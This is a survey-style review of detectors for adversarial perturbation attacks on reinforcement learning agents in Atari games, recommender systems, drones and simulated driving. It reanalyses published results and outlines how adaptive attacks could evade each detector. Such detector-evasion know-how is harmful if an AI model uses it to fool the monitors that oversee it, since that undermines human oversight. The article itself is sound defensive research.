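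Visual foresight did better than three detectors borrowed from image classification, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector. Lin and colleagues reported the results as curves of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the true positive rate). They gave no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so there is no single accuracy figure to compare with later tests. Half of all steps were under attack, so precision is also much higher than it would be if attacks were rare.

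They counted an attack only if it changed the agent's action, reasoning that including failed attempts could inflate the scores. The rule also suits visual foresight, which can't detect an attack that leaves the policy's output unchanged.

Agents that switched to the predicted screen after an alarm kept most of their score even when the attacker hit a large share of the steps, while agents that made a random move did not. In Pong, Lin and colleagues also tested predictors saved at several stages of training and found that detection improved as prediction error fell. They therefore expected the method to work in games and controlled indoor robotics, where the next image is fairly predictable. They saw no simple way to extend it to open surroundings.

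### One perturbation for every screen

In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021, presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2022), Tekgul, Shelly Wang, Marchal and N. Asokan looked for attacks that work while the game is running. FGSM is fast enough, at about 1.3 milliseconds per decision in Pong, but it computes its pattern for all four screens in an observation at once. Three of those screens are already in the agent's memory by then, so the attacker would have to rewrite them there. OSFW, an attack from 2019, averages gradients over the opening of each episode and applies the resulting pattern to the rest. Computing that pattern took 5.3 seconds, while a new screen arrives every 17 milliseconds.

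A universal perturbation avoids both problems. It is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and can add to any screen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2017. Tekgul and Marchal's attacker records one episode, copies the victim's network, and keeps only the critical observations, where the network assigns much higher values to some actions than to others. The attacker goes through these one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change the action, the attacker adds the smallest extra change that does, and trims the result to the budget. The attacker stops once the pattern changes the action on 95% of the observations. In Pong, computing the pattern took between 11 seconds and just over two minutes. During play, the attacker only has to add it to each screen, which takes 0.027 milliseconds.

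There are two versions. UAP-S has a separate pattern for each of the four screens in an observation, and UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. Tekgul and Marchal also turned OSFW into a universal attack, OSFW(U), by averaging the gradient over k recorded observations and keeping only its sign:

$$r = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{s_i} J(\theta, s_i, \hat{a}_i)\Big)$$

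Here â is the action the victim chose. They attacked agents trained with three algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) in Pong, Freeway and Breakout. At a budget of 0.01, FGSM, OSFW and the three universal attacks all destroyed the agents' performance, except for the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise had little effect. On two simulated robots, the attacks needed a budget of about 0.2 because the attacker could only lower the network's value estimate, and lowering it doesn't always change the action.

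The universal perturbation is still a competitive attack. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for attacking DreamerV3, an agent that acts on an internal memory of past images. In a simulated walking task with a perturbation budget of 24/255, it cut the reward by 23%, compared with 26% for their new attack and only 2% for a 2020 attack that computes a new pattern for every image. By their measure, the universal pattern also doesn't change from one image to the next, so a detector that looks for flickering noise would not detect it.

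### The 2017 detector against the newer attacks

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt visual foresight for their own DQN agents in Pong and Freeway and chose the threshold that gave the best detection and recovery. The table gives the average score over ten games without and with the detector. An unattacked agent scored 21 in Pong either way. In Freeway, its score fell from 34 to 32 with the detector, probably because false alarms made the agent act on predicted screens.

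| Game | Budget ε | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | −21.0 → 21.0 | −20.0 → −19.7 | −21.0 → 0.7 | −19.8 → 0.4 | −21.0 → −21.0 |
| Pong | 0.02 | −19.9 → 21.0 | −21.0 → −19.7 | −20.8 → 9.4 | −20.0 → 5.3 | −21.0 → −20.5 |
| Pong | 0.05 | −20.5 → 21.0 | −21.0 → −20.0 | −20.6 → 7.6 | −20.0 → −14.1 | −21.0 → −21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 0.0 → 32.6 | 2.0 → 24.1 | 2.1 → 22.9 | 4.0 → 25.8 | 0.5 → 20.9 |
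| Freeway | 0.02 | 0.0 → 32.6 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 0.1 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 25.6 | 0.0 → 4.4 |
| Freeway | 0.05 | 0.0 → 32.6 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 2.2 → 29.0 | 2.2 → 23.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Visual foresight restored the full score at every budget against FGSM, which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. These budgets are 3 to 17 times larger than those in 2017, so budget size alone can't explain the detector's failures against the other attacks. Under OSFW and OSFW(U), the Pong agent did almost as badly as it would have with no detector, and so did the Freeway agent at the highest budget. Results against UAP-S and UAP-O fell in between. The type of attack therefore mattered more than the budget for visual foresight. By contrast, agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method kept a perfect score in Pong against all five attacks at a budget of 0.01 and lost badly against all five at 0.02.

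In later slides, Tekgul and colleagues call visual foresight "ineffective against universal perturbations". That is too strong for UAP-S, under which the Freeway agent never scored below 22.9 points. The paper's description of visual foresight as effective against UAP-S is also too strong, since the Pong agent averaged only 0.7 out of 21 at 0.01. Tekgul and Marchal also report that the agent lost none of its ten games under that attack. A win in Pong scores at least one point, so ten wins can't average 0.7. Either the two figures come from different games or some games stopped before anyone reached 21.

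These scores don't measure detection rates, because an agent with a low score may have received no alarm, or may have received one and then acted on a bad prediction. The rebuilt detector also differs from the original, which compares full sets of probabilities. The rebuilt version compares only the values that the agent's network assigns to two actions, the one chosen on the received input and the one chosen on the predicted input.

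Tekgul and Marchal note that the detector's performance depends on its predictor and threshold, but both were the same in the tests against FGSM. One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the rebuilt detector predicts only the newest of the four screens, so the policy's second run still includes three attacked ones. FGSM fits its pattern to one exact set of four screens, so replacing one may be enough to make the attack fail. A universal perturbation works on almost any screen, so three attacked screens may be enough to cause the same wrong action again, in which case the detector raises no alarm. The remaining attacked screens may have more effect with OSFW(U) than with UAP-S or UAP-O because its patterns are bolder at the same budget.

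### Checking the order of the agent's actions

AD3, the action distribution divergence detector, doesn't look at the screen. It counts how often each action follows each other action. In 12 clean games it learns the usual probabilities, for example how likely "up" is after "up". During play it keeps the same counts for the current game and measures how far they have drifted from the learned ones, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions Q and P, this is

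$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

which is 0 when they are identical. Another 24 clean games supply the threshold, which is a high percentile of the divergences that occur without an attacker. AD3 ignores the first part of every game, when the counts are too small to mean much, and then raises the alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a time window.

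Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 at a budget of 0.01 over ten episodes. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Game | Agent | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN, A2C and PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway | DQN | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Freeway | A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
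| Freeway | PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 |
| Breakout | DQN | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Breakout | A2C | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Breakout | PPO | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, AD3 detects all known perturbations against such agents, but the results in the Freeway and Breakout rows contradict this. The figures also probably overstate how well AD3 detects attacks, because its settings were tuned to known ones. AD3 learns only from clean games, but Tekgul and Marchal searched for the settings with the best combined precision and recall for each game and agent, and recall can only be measured on attacked games. Wu and colleagues still list AD3 among detection defences in their 2025 survey.

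Most of the attacks that AD3 missed in Freeway did little harm. AD3 has little to measure when an attack changes few of the agent's actions. OSFW(U), for instance, changed as few as 20 to 30% of the PPO agent's actions in some episodes, and the agent's average score stayed high.

In the slides for their conference talk, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues report that AD3 has a high false positive rate in Breakout for the DQN and PPO agents. They did not run visual foresight on Breakout. If the AD3 test had equal numbers of clean and attacked games, catching every attack with a precision of 0.7 would mean false alarms in about four of every ten clean games.

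The cause is that an attacked agent can lose at Breakout within 112 time steps, so AD3 has to start checking after 60 steps to raise the alarm in time. In Pong it waits for 400. After 60 steps, AD3 has seen each pair of actions only a few times, so the observed frequencies are far from the learned probabilities even without an attack. Sampling noise in the KL divergence is roughly inversely proportional to the number of actions counted, so it is nearly seven times as large after 60 actions as after 400. The Freeway results support this explanation. The thresholds for the DQN and PPO agents were at lower percentiles there than in Breakout, but AD3 waited at least 200 steps and raised no false alarms.

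Ten episodes is also a small sample. For the PPO agent in Breakout, precision was 1.0 in the FGSM test and 0.8 in the other four, although AD3 had the same settings throughout. False alarms happen in clean games, so the attack used in the other games can't affect them, and the difference is probably due to chance.

Tekgul and Marchal also report that the DQN agent with AD3 lost none of its Pong games at budgets of 0.01 and 0.02. They assumed that the agent suspends the game when the alarm sounds, and they counted every suspended game as not lost. The result therefore shows only that the alarm came before the end of each game, not that the agent played well. AD3 can't raise an alarm during the first 400 decisions, which is about 27 seconds of Pong. In many tasks outside games, an agent also can't suspend what it is doing.

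### What an adaptive attack would have to do

Neither detector was tested against an adaptive attack. Lin and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know about the defence. Tekgul and Marchal list evading detection among the attacker's goals, but the only step they take towards it is keeping the perturbation small, and none of their attacks includes a detector's score in its objective. The detectors' performance against an adaptive attack can therefore only be inferred from how they work.

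To evade visual foresight, an attacker would have to mislead the policy on the received screen and on the predicted one in the same way. If G is the predictor and δ the perturbation added to each screen, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\;\text{harm} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big\|\pi(x_t+\delta_t)-\pi\big(G(x_{t-m:t-1}+\delta_{t-m:t-1},\,a_{t-m:t-1})\big)\big\|_1 \le H$$

with every δ within the budget. Both networks have usable gradients, so an attacker with full access could search for a solution in the ordinary way. The hardest moment would be the start. When the first attacked screen arrives, the earlier screens are clean and the prediction is accurate, so the attacker may shift the action probabilities only slightly. The attack would have to build up gradually, with false observations that stay consistent over time, or be in place from the first screen of the game.

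Lin and colleagues argued in 2017 that an attacker who has to start several steps early is easier to notice, and that no known predictor could be made to output a screen that fools another network. The first argument is weak against a universal perturbation, which covers every screen anyway. On the second, *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) found that changes too small to see can ruin the output of modern models that predict video from actions. Ruining a prediction is easier than steering it, and a ruined prediction would probably set off the alarm. But the agent then acts on that prediction, so an attacker might do harm by triggering the alarm on purpose. *SteerTrace* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to steering. It used one fixed perturbation to push a robot model's actions towards a chosen target while the predicted future stayed close to normal, though in this case the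 same model produced both the actions and the prediction.

AD3 looks easier to evade, because it measures only how often actions follow one another. An attacker could cause wrong actions in the usual order, or simply cause fewer of them. If the attack alters a small share f of the action pairs, so that the current distribution is a mixture of the clean distribution P and some other distribution R, the divergence is approximately

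$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((1-f)P+fR\,\|\,P\big)\approx \frac{f^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{(R_i-P_i)^2}{P_i}$$

so halving the share of altered pairs cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The real drop could be smaller, because a wrong move changes the game and the agent may then make unusual moves of its own to recover.

Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could evade AD3 by attacking less often, but they expect this to weaken the attack. The loss might be small in Pong, where a single wrong move at the right moment can lose the point. They did not test AD3 against an attack, known since 2017, that acts only when the agent strongly prefers one action.

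## Detectors trained on one attack and tested on others

Visual foresight and AD3 learn from unattacked games. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of an attack, so the obvious test is to try them on a different attack. In early work on images, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* that detectors trained on one attack also caught similar and weaker ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a comparable detector that did worse. It missed JSMA when trained on FGSM, and when trained at one budget it missed attacks at other budgets, especially smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues conclude that most defences suit particular attacks and often fail on unfamiliar ones.

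### A detector for recommender systems

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a detector of attacks on an agent that recommends products in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems*. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Recommender Systems*. The agent starts at a user and follows a path of at most four steps through a graph of users and products. Its observations are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent users, products and the relations between them. People can't easily tell whether an embedding is false, so an attacker can make larger changes to it than to a picture without being noticed.

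The detector uses the agent's actions rather than the embeddings. A recurrent network processes the path step by step, and a classifier then estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. The data came from Amazon reviews of beauty products, cellphones and clothing. For each category, the researchers attacked the agent on 10,000 users, trained and validated the detector on 100,000 paths, and tested it on 100,000 paths per attack.

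The experiments used only one training attack, so the results form a single row in a table of training attacks against test attacks. The 2020 paper identifies that attack as the ℓ1 version of FGSM. The 2022 paper gives it as the ℓ1 version in one place and the ℓ∞ version in another.

Three of the six test attacks are versions of FGSM. If g is the gradient of the agent's loss and d is the number of values in the observation, two of them are

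$$\delta_\infty = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and the ℓ1 version changes only the value with the largest gradient. JSMA and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the agent's choice changes, also use gradients. The sixth, the counterfactual attack, combines parts of two genuine states that a causal model treats as independent of each other.

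The table gives the share of paths that the detector flagged. NDCG measures how close the right products are to the top of a list, so a lower value means a more harmful attack. The distance column compares the agent's actions under each attack with its actions under the ℓ1 attack.

| Test attack | NDCG, Beauty | Distance from ℓ1 attack, Beauty | Flagged, Beauty | Flagged, Cellphones | Flagged, Clothing |
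|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.654 (2020), 5.449 (2022) | 0.620 | about 8% | about 19% | about 8% |
| FGSM ℓ1, ε = 0.1 | 2.695 | 0.010 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 86.6% |
| FGSM ℓ∞, ε = 0.5 | 2.830 | 0.011 | 87.1% | 75.2% | 87.9% |
| JSMA | 2.984 | 0.034 | 79.3% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 3.280 | 0.458 | 84.0% | – | – |
| Counterfactual | 5.324 | 0.273 | 89.5% | – | – |
| FGSM ℓ2, ε = 1.0 | 4.567 | 0.573 | 11.9% | 59.3% | 9.9% |

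Neither paper reports false positive rates. The rates in the first row follow from the published precision P and recall R, on the assumption that the test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked paths:

$$\text{false positive rate} = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Wang and colleagues claim that the detector generalises because all the attacks push the agent towards similar actions. The distances they report support this only for the ℓ∞ attack and JSMA. By this measure, both are almost indistinguishable from the ℓ1 attack used for training, so detecting them is little more than detecting the training attack again. DeepFool is better evidence because it was much further from the ℓ1 attack and did real damage, and the detector still caught 84% of it.

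In two categories, the detector flagged paths under the ℓ2 attack hardly more often than clean ones. But that attack did little harm. In Clothing, NDCG was slightly higher with the attack than without it. In Beauty, NDCG fell by 2% against the 2020 baseline and by 16% against the 2022 baseline. However, the 2022 paper reports exactly the same attack results as the 2020 paper, so the 16% may come from comparing old attacks with a newer recommender. The attack's weakness is surprising, because at these settings its perturbation is twice as large as the ℓ∞ attack's in Euclidean distance. Raising ε to 20 made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that embeddings behave differently from pixels, but a fault in the attack's code could also explain the result.

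The counterfactual attack, the only one not based on gradients, lowered NDCG by just 2% from the 2022 baseline. The implied false positive rate in that test was also higher, at 10%, so something other than the attack may have changed. If the test used a newer version of the recommender, the detector may have been responding partly to the difference between versions.

### Weaker and less frequent attacks

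The detector also did worse when the attack it was trained on was weaker at test time. On Beauty, it caught 92.7% of ℓ1 attacks at a setting of 0.3, 87.2% at 0.08, 75.4% at 0.04 and 36.2% at 0.02. The papers label these settings as frequencies, but they are probably budgets, because the detection rate at the training budget of 0.1 was 89.0%, which falls between the rates at 0.3 and 0.08.

Another test varied the frequency of strategically timed attacks, which alter only the steps where the agent strongly prefers one action. Attacking a third to a half of the steps was enough to substantially reduce the quality of the recommendations. The detector caught 91.2% of paths when the attacker altered 57.9% of steps, 87.9% at 31.6%, and only 40.1% at 11.8%.

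Part of that last drop may come from how the test counted paths. A path has at most four steps, so an attacker who alters 11.8% of steps can affect no more than about 47% of paths. If the test counted every path from the attacked run as an attack, more than half of those paths contained no altered steps.

### Drone detectors that read explanations

For a simulated drone, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built detectors that read explanations of the agent's decisions. The drone flies around obstacles to a goal 20 metres ahead, guided by depth images and by the distance and bearing to the goal. The explanations are SHAP values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. They approximate the Shapley value from game theory:

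$$\Phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all inputs, and f(S) is the network's output when it has only the inputs in S. The value for input i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. On a clean depth image, the pixels with large values tend to lie along the edges of obstacles. Hickling and colleagues expected an attack to shift some of this value to the pixels it altered.

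They tried three networks:

| Detector | What it reads | Accuracy | Time to compute SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SHAP values for the depth images | 56% | 13.14 s |
| Convolutional | SHAP values arranged as images | 80% | 13.33 s |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 48 SHAP values from an inner layer, over ten steps | 90–91% | 0.019 s |

The fully connected network was almost useless, since chance is 50%. The convolutional network is too slow to use in flight, but the LSTM is fast enough to check every decision.

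The researchers trained and tested the detectors on the same attack, the basic iterative method with 20 steps and a budget of 1/255, which they chose after comparing it with FGSM. They tested the convolutional network on a different obstacle course, and this showed that it could cope with new scenery, but they used the same attack there too.

The scores aren't comparable with those for visual foresight either, because Lin and colleagues left out attacks that did not change the agent's action, while Hickling and colleagues included them. Only about six in ten attacks changed the drone's turn by a large amount, and Hickling and colleagues suspect that this limited the convolutional network's accuracy. They also report that attacks cut the course completion rate from 97% to 35%. But for the attacked flights they switched off a safety mechanism that steers the drone away from obstacles, and without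 it the completion rate was only 80% even when the drone wasn't attacked.

An alarm from the detector is meant to stop the drone. If the LSTM's errors are evenly divided between clean and attacked inputs, its false positive rate is about 9%. A flight takes more than 30 decisions, so at that rate an unattacked drone would get about three false alarms before it reached the goal.

*ASGARD* (2026), a drone defence that protects commands rather than observations, was trained only on attacks on pitch and then tested on attacks on roll, thrust and gain. Under the new attacks, it completed 77% of missions and crashed in 7%. ARMOR, another defence with the same training, completed 49% and crashed in 35%. These results measure recovery rather than detection, and the new attacks differ from the training attacks mainly in which command they alter.

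### Detectors that learn only from clean data

*Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, tested eleven standard anomaly detectors on a simulated car's driving policy. The detectors took as input the activations of both hidden layers of the policy network, which the network computes anyway to drive the car. They were trained on 500 clean observations, each from a separate episode, and tested on 1,000 clean observations and 1,000 from each attack.

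Of Pintor and colleagues' three attacks, Brake always pushes the car to slow down, Speed pushes it to accelerate, and Lane-changing alternates between left and right. All three use PGD with an ℓ2 budget, so the test covers one attack method with three goals. At the largest budget, eight detectors had an area under the ROC curve of 1.00 for all three attacks, and the weakest had 0.90 or 0.91. Pintor and colleagues say they tested only sensor attacks, not adversarial policies.

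They also report that a detector set to a 10% false positive rate prevented crashes. In that test, an alarm ended the episode, as if the car had pulled over safely. An episode lasts up to 40 decisions, so if false alarms were independent, 98% of clean episodes that would otherwise run to full length would end early. Some of the fall in crashes may therefore come from stopping cars that were in no danger.

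Majadas, García and Fernández (2024), in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, treat an attack as a change in how the environment seems to work. Their detector examines transitions, each of which consists of an observation, the action taken, the next observation and the reward. It groups about 25,000 clean transitions into as many as 1,024 clusters. A new transition τ raises the alarm if it is too far from the nearest cluster centre c:

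$$d(\tau, c_j) > \beta_j, \qquad \beta_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} d(\tau_i,c_j)$$

In a small maze, for example, this catches an attacker who shows the agent a real square that the agent could not have reached in one move.

They tested the detector in a grid world and three simple control tasks, with observations of at most six numbers. There were four attacks:

- The uniform attack strikes at every step.
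- The strategically timed attack works much as it did on the recommender system.
- The Q-value attack strikes when the agent expects a high reward.
- The multi-objective attack learns when to strike and which change to make, trading damage against the number of strikes.

All four attacks draw from the same six preset changes to the observation, so they differ mostly in timing. None computes a perturbation from the agent's gradients.

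With 1,024 clusters, the published detection accuracy ranged from 0.61 for the uniform attack in the mountain-car task to 1.00 for several attacks in the grid. The detection threshold, β, is the average distance within a cluster, so clean transitions will often exceed it unless they all lie equally far from the centre. The accuracy figures therefore mean little without the false positive rate at that threshold. In Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed pendulum, the detector's published accuracy is 1.00 against the strategically timed attack, but Majadas and colleagues report a relatively poor ROC result for the same attack.

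The multi-objective attack was generally the easiest to detect, although it was designed to attack infrequently. It pushed the agent into situations that were rare in the clean data, and the agent kept producing unusual transitions after the attack stopped. The test counted these later alarms as false positives, though an operator might well want them.

### Why success across related attacks is weak evidence

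Gradient attacks on the same network start from the same or similar gradients and may push the agent towards the same wrong actions. A classifier can learn a trace that these attacks share and then recognise all of them.

*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained an image detector on each of eight attacks in turn and tested it on all eight, a full comparison that the recommender study lacks. After training on FGSM, the detector's average accuracy on other gradient attacks was 99.80%, but its macro-F1 score (an average that combines precision and recall for clean and attacked images) was 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper describes as a physical perturbation. Training on TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM, raised the TIPIM score to 98.12%. An average over all the test attacks would hide this difference because most of them are closely related.

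Detectors can have trouble even with a gradient attack if it is different enough, as visual foresight did with some universal perturbations and Metzen's detector did with Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the car's anomaly detectors, the test on PGD shows only that PGD produces unusual activity in the network. PGD's objective does not include keeping that activity normal.

An adaptive attack does have such a reason. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues described one that maximises

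$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{classifier}} + \sigma\,J_{\text{detector}}$$

where a larger σ puts more weight on evading the detector. None of the four detectors for agents described here was tested against anything similar.

The drone's LSTM detector looks vulnerable to the feature matching that Tramèr and colleagues used against image detectors. Its SHAP values depend on the drone's position data and on 48 numbers that the network extracts from 163,840 pixel values, so many different images must produce nearly the same 48 numbers. An attacker could look for a small perturbation that makes an image produce nearly the same numbers as a clean scene in which the drone would turn the other way. The detector would then receive ordinary SHAP values for a wrong decision, although a sudden switch might still show up in its ten-step record.

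The car detector may be harder to evade this way because it reads the first hidden layer as well as the second. The first layer has 256 units to represent a short list of nearby vehicles, so it probably preserves most of the information about the scene. The attacker would have to make the input match a different but believable traffic situation, and the perturbation budget might be too small for that.

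## A curvature-based detector for Atari agents, tested by its authors against adaptive attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) introduces a detector called SO-INRD (second-order identification of non-robust directions) and tests it against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. The designers of visual foresight, AD3 and the trained classifiers had not tested their own detectors this way. SO-INRD examines one observation at a time and measures how the agent's policy reacts to a further small change. In seven Atari games, it caught between 71% and 99% of Carlini-Wagner attacks that were not designed to evade it, at a false positive rate of 1%. When the same attack was adapted to evade the detector, it caught between 38% and 85%.

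### How SO-INRD measures curvature

The detector starts from a cost J, the cross-entropy between a target distribution τ over the actions and the agent's policy:

$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The detector uses π* as its target, which puts all the probability on the action the agent ranks highest. This leaves only one term in the sum, so J is the negative logarithm of that action's probability. J therefore rises as the agent's confidence in its choice falls. For example, if the top-ranked action is "up", J is 0.11 when the agent gives it a probability of 90% and 0.69 when the probability is 50%.

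The detector keeps this target fixed, moves the observation by a small step η, and compares the actual cost with a straight-line prediction from the gradient:

$$\tilde J(s,\eta) = J(s,\pi^*) + \nabla_s J(s,\pi^*)\cdot\eta, \qquad \mathcal{L}(s,\eta) = J(s+\eta,\pi^*) - \tilde J(s,\eta)$$

Suppose the cost is 0.10 before the step and a straight-line estimate from the gradient puts it at 0.60 afterward. If the actual cost is then 0.30, the curve has bent well below the line and 𝓛 is −0.30. If it is 0.55, the curve is nearly straight and 𝓛 is −0.05.

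A full account of the curvature would require the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of J. For four Atari screens of 84 by 84 pixels, it has about 800 million entries. Its most negative eigenvalue gives the sharpest downward bend in any direction, but computing that at every step would take far too long. SO-INRD checks a single direction, the signed gradient that FGSM also uses:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)}{\|\nabla_s J\|_2}$$

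This takes one gradient computation and two runs of the policy per observation. For a small step, 𝓛 is approximately ½ηᵀ(∇²J)η. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen leave out the ½, which doesn't affect the alarms because the detector compares each value of 𝓛 only with the usual spread of 𝓛.

That spread comes from a clean run of the agent, which supplies the mean and the standard deviation σ of 𝓛. The alarm sounds when

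$$|\mathcal{L}(s,\eta) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\,\sigma$$

and the designers choose t to give the false positive rate they want. If the clean mean in the example were −0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.08 and t = 3, the detector would flag anything above −0.06 or below −0.54. In clean play, 𝓛 was generally negative and closely bunched. Under attack it was higher.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen developed this design from a simpler detector, FO-INRD, which adds random noise to the observation and records how much the cost changes. If the cost were linear over such small distances, the average change would be zero for both clean and attacked observations. The two averages clearly differed, which suggested a difference in curvature.

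### Why an attack should affect the curvature

The theory behind SO-INRD models the attacker as minimising

$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D(s)$$

Here τ is the action the attacker wants, and D is a convex function that measures the distance from the true observation. No eigenvalue of D's Hessian exceeds a constant c. If the search ends at a local minimum s*, the proposition states that

$$\lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla_s^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) \ge -c$$

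The proof takes one line. Let v be the unit vector along which J bends downward most sharply. At a local minimum, f cannot bend downward in any direction, so

$$0 \le v^\top \nabla^2 f(s^*)\,v = v^\top \nabla^2 J(s^*,\tau)\,v + v^\top \nabla^2 D(s^*)\,v \le \lambda_{\min}\big(\nabla^2 J(s^*,\tau)\big) + c$$

and subtracting c from both sides gives the result. In other words, if J bent downward more sharply than D bends upward, the attacker could lower f further by moving that way. Once the attack has succeeded, the attacker's target is also the action the agent ranks highest, so the proposition and the detector refer to the same cost.

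Atari networks complicate this, because they usually consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces. Within each piece the cost can only curve upward, so almost no single point, clean or attacked, has the negative curvature that the theory describes. The negative values of 𝓛 must come from steps long enough to cross from one piece to another. Fortunately, the same reasoning works for a finite step. At s* the gradients of J and D cancel, and f is no lower at s* + η than at s*, which gives

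$$\mathcal{L}(s^*,\eta) \ge -\big[D(s^*+\eta) - D(s^*) - \nabla D(s^*)\cdot\eta\big] \ge -\tfrac{c}{2}\|\eta\|_2^2$$

provided that the step stays within the region where s* is the lowest point.

The proposition limits how negative 𝓛 can be for an attacked observation, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen don't prove that 𝓛 must be more negative for a clean one. They argue informally that training adjusts the network's weights over all the observations the agent meets, so there is no particular reason to expect it to flatten the cost around any one of them. They also acknowledge that real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, and that some, like FGSM, minimise a different function.

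### Six unaware attacks

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested agents trained with DDQN, a refinement of DQN. The six attacks were FGSM, two multi-step versions of it that use momentum (MI-FGSM and a Nesterov version), DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the elastic-net attack, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that favours changing fewer pixels.

They described SO-INRD as the first method to investigate the detection of adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, although visual foresight had been published six years earlier. They compared it with OAO, the odds-based image detector that Roth and colleagues introduced in *The Odds are Odd* (2019), but not with visual foresight or AD3.

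The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Each cell gives the mean rate over the seven games, then the lowest and highest rates.

| Attack | SO-INRD | FO-INRD | OAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 (0.994–1.000) | 0.771 (0.413–0.990) | 0.619 (0.264–0.911) |
| MI-FGSM | 0.983 (0.910–1.000) | 0.815 (0.470–0.991) | 0.685 (0.499–0.929) |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.964 (0.865–1.000) | 0.805 (0.574–0.997) | 0.712 (0.517–0.925) |
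| DeepFool | 0.929 (0.860–0.996) | 0.770 (0.268–0.936) | 0.435 (0.234–0.611) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.855 (0.713–0.988) | 0.549 (0.119–0.785) | 0.036 (0.004–0.118) |
| Elastic net | 0.800 (0.687–0.943) | 0.503 (0.212–0.743) | 0.101 (0.014–0.210) |

OAO caught 62% of FGSM attacks on average but less than 4% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, although neither attack is designed to evade it. In Seaquest, it flagged 0.4% of the Carlini-Wagner observations, a lower rate than for clean ones.

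This is surprising, because the random noise that OAO adds should easily undo a perturbation that only just changes the decision. One possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that an Atari agent often gives two actions almost equal scores. Noise would then change which one scores higher on many clean screens too, and the threshold would have to be high to keep false alarms at 1%.

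OAO already had a poor record on images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) tried to bypass it within months of OAO's publication. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports the criticism that OAO rests on the common misconception that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them.

SO-INRD also did worst against the Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks, and the proposition may explain why. If the Carlini-Wagner attack gives the cost a weight w and the squared distance a weight of 1, dividing the objective by w gives c = 2/w. The attack searches for the smallest change that works, which favours a small w and therefore a loose limit on the curvature. The elastic-net attack adds the sum of the absolute changes to the objective. That sum has a sharp corner at zero, so no finite c exists and the proposition does not apply. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

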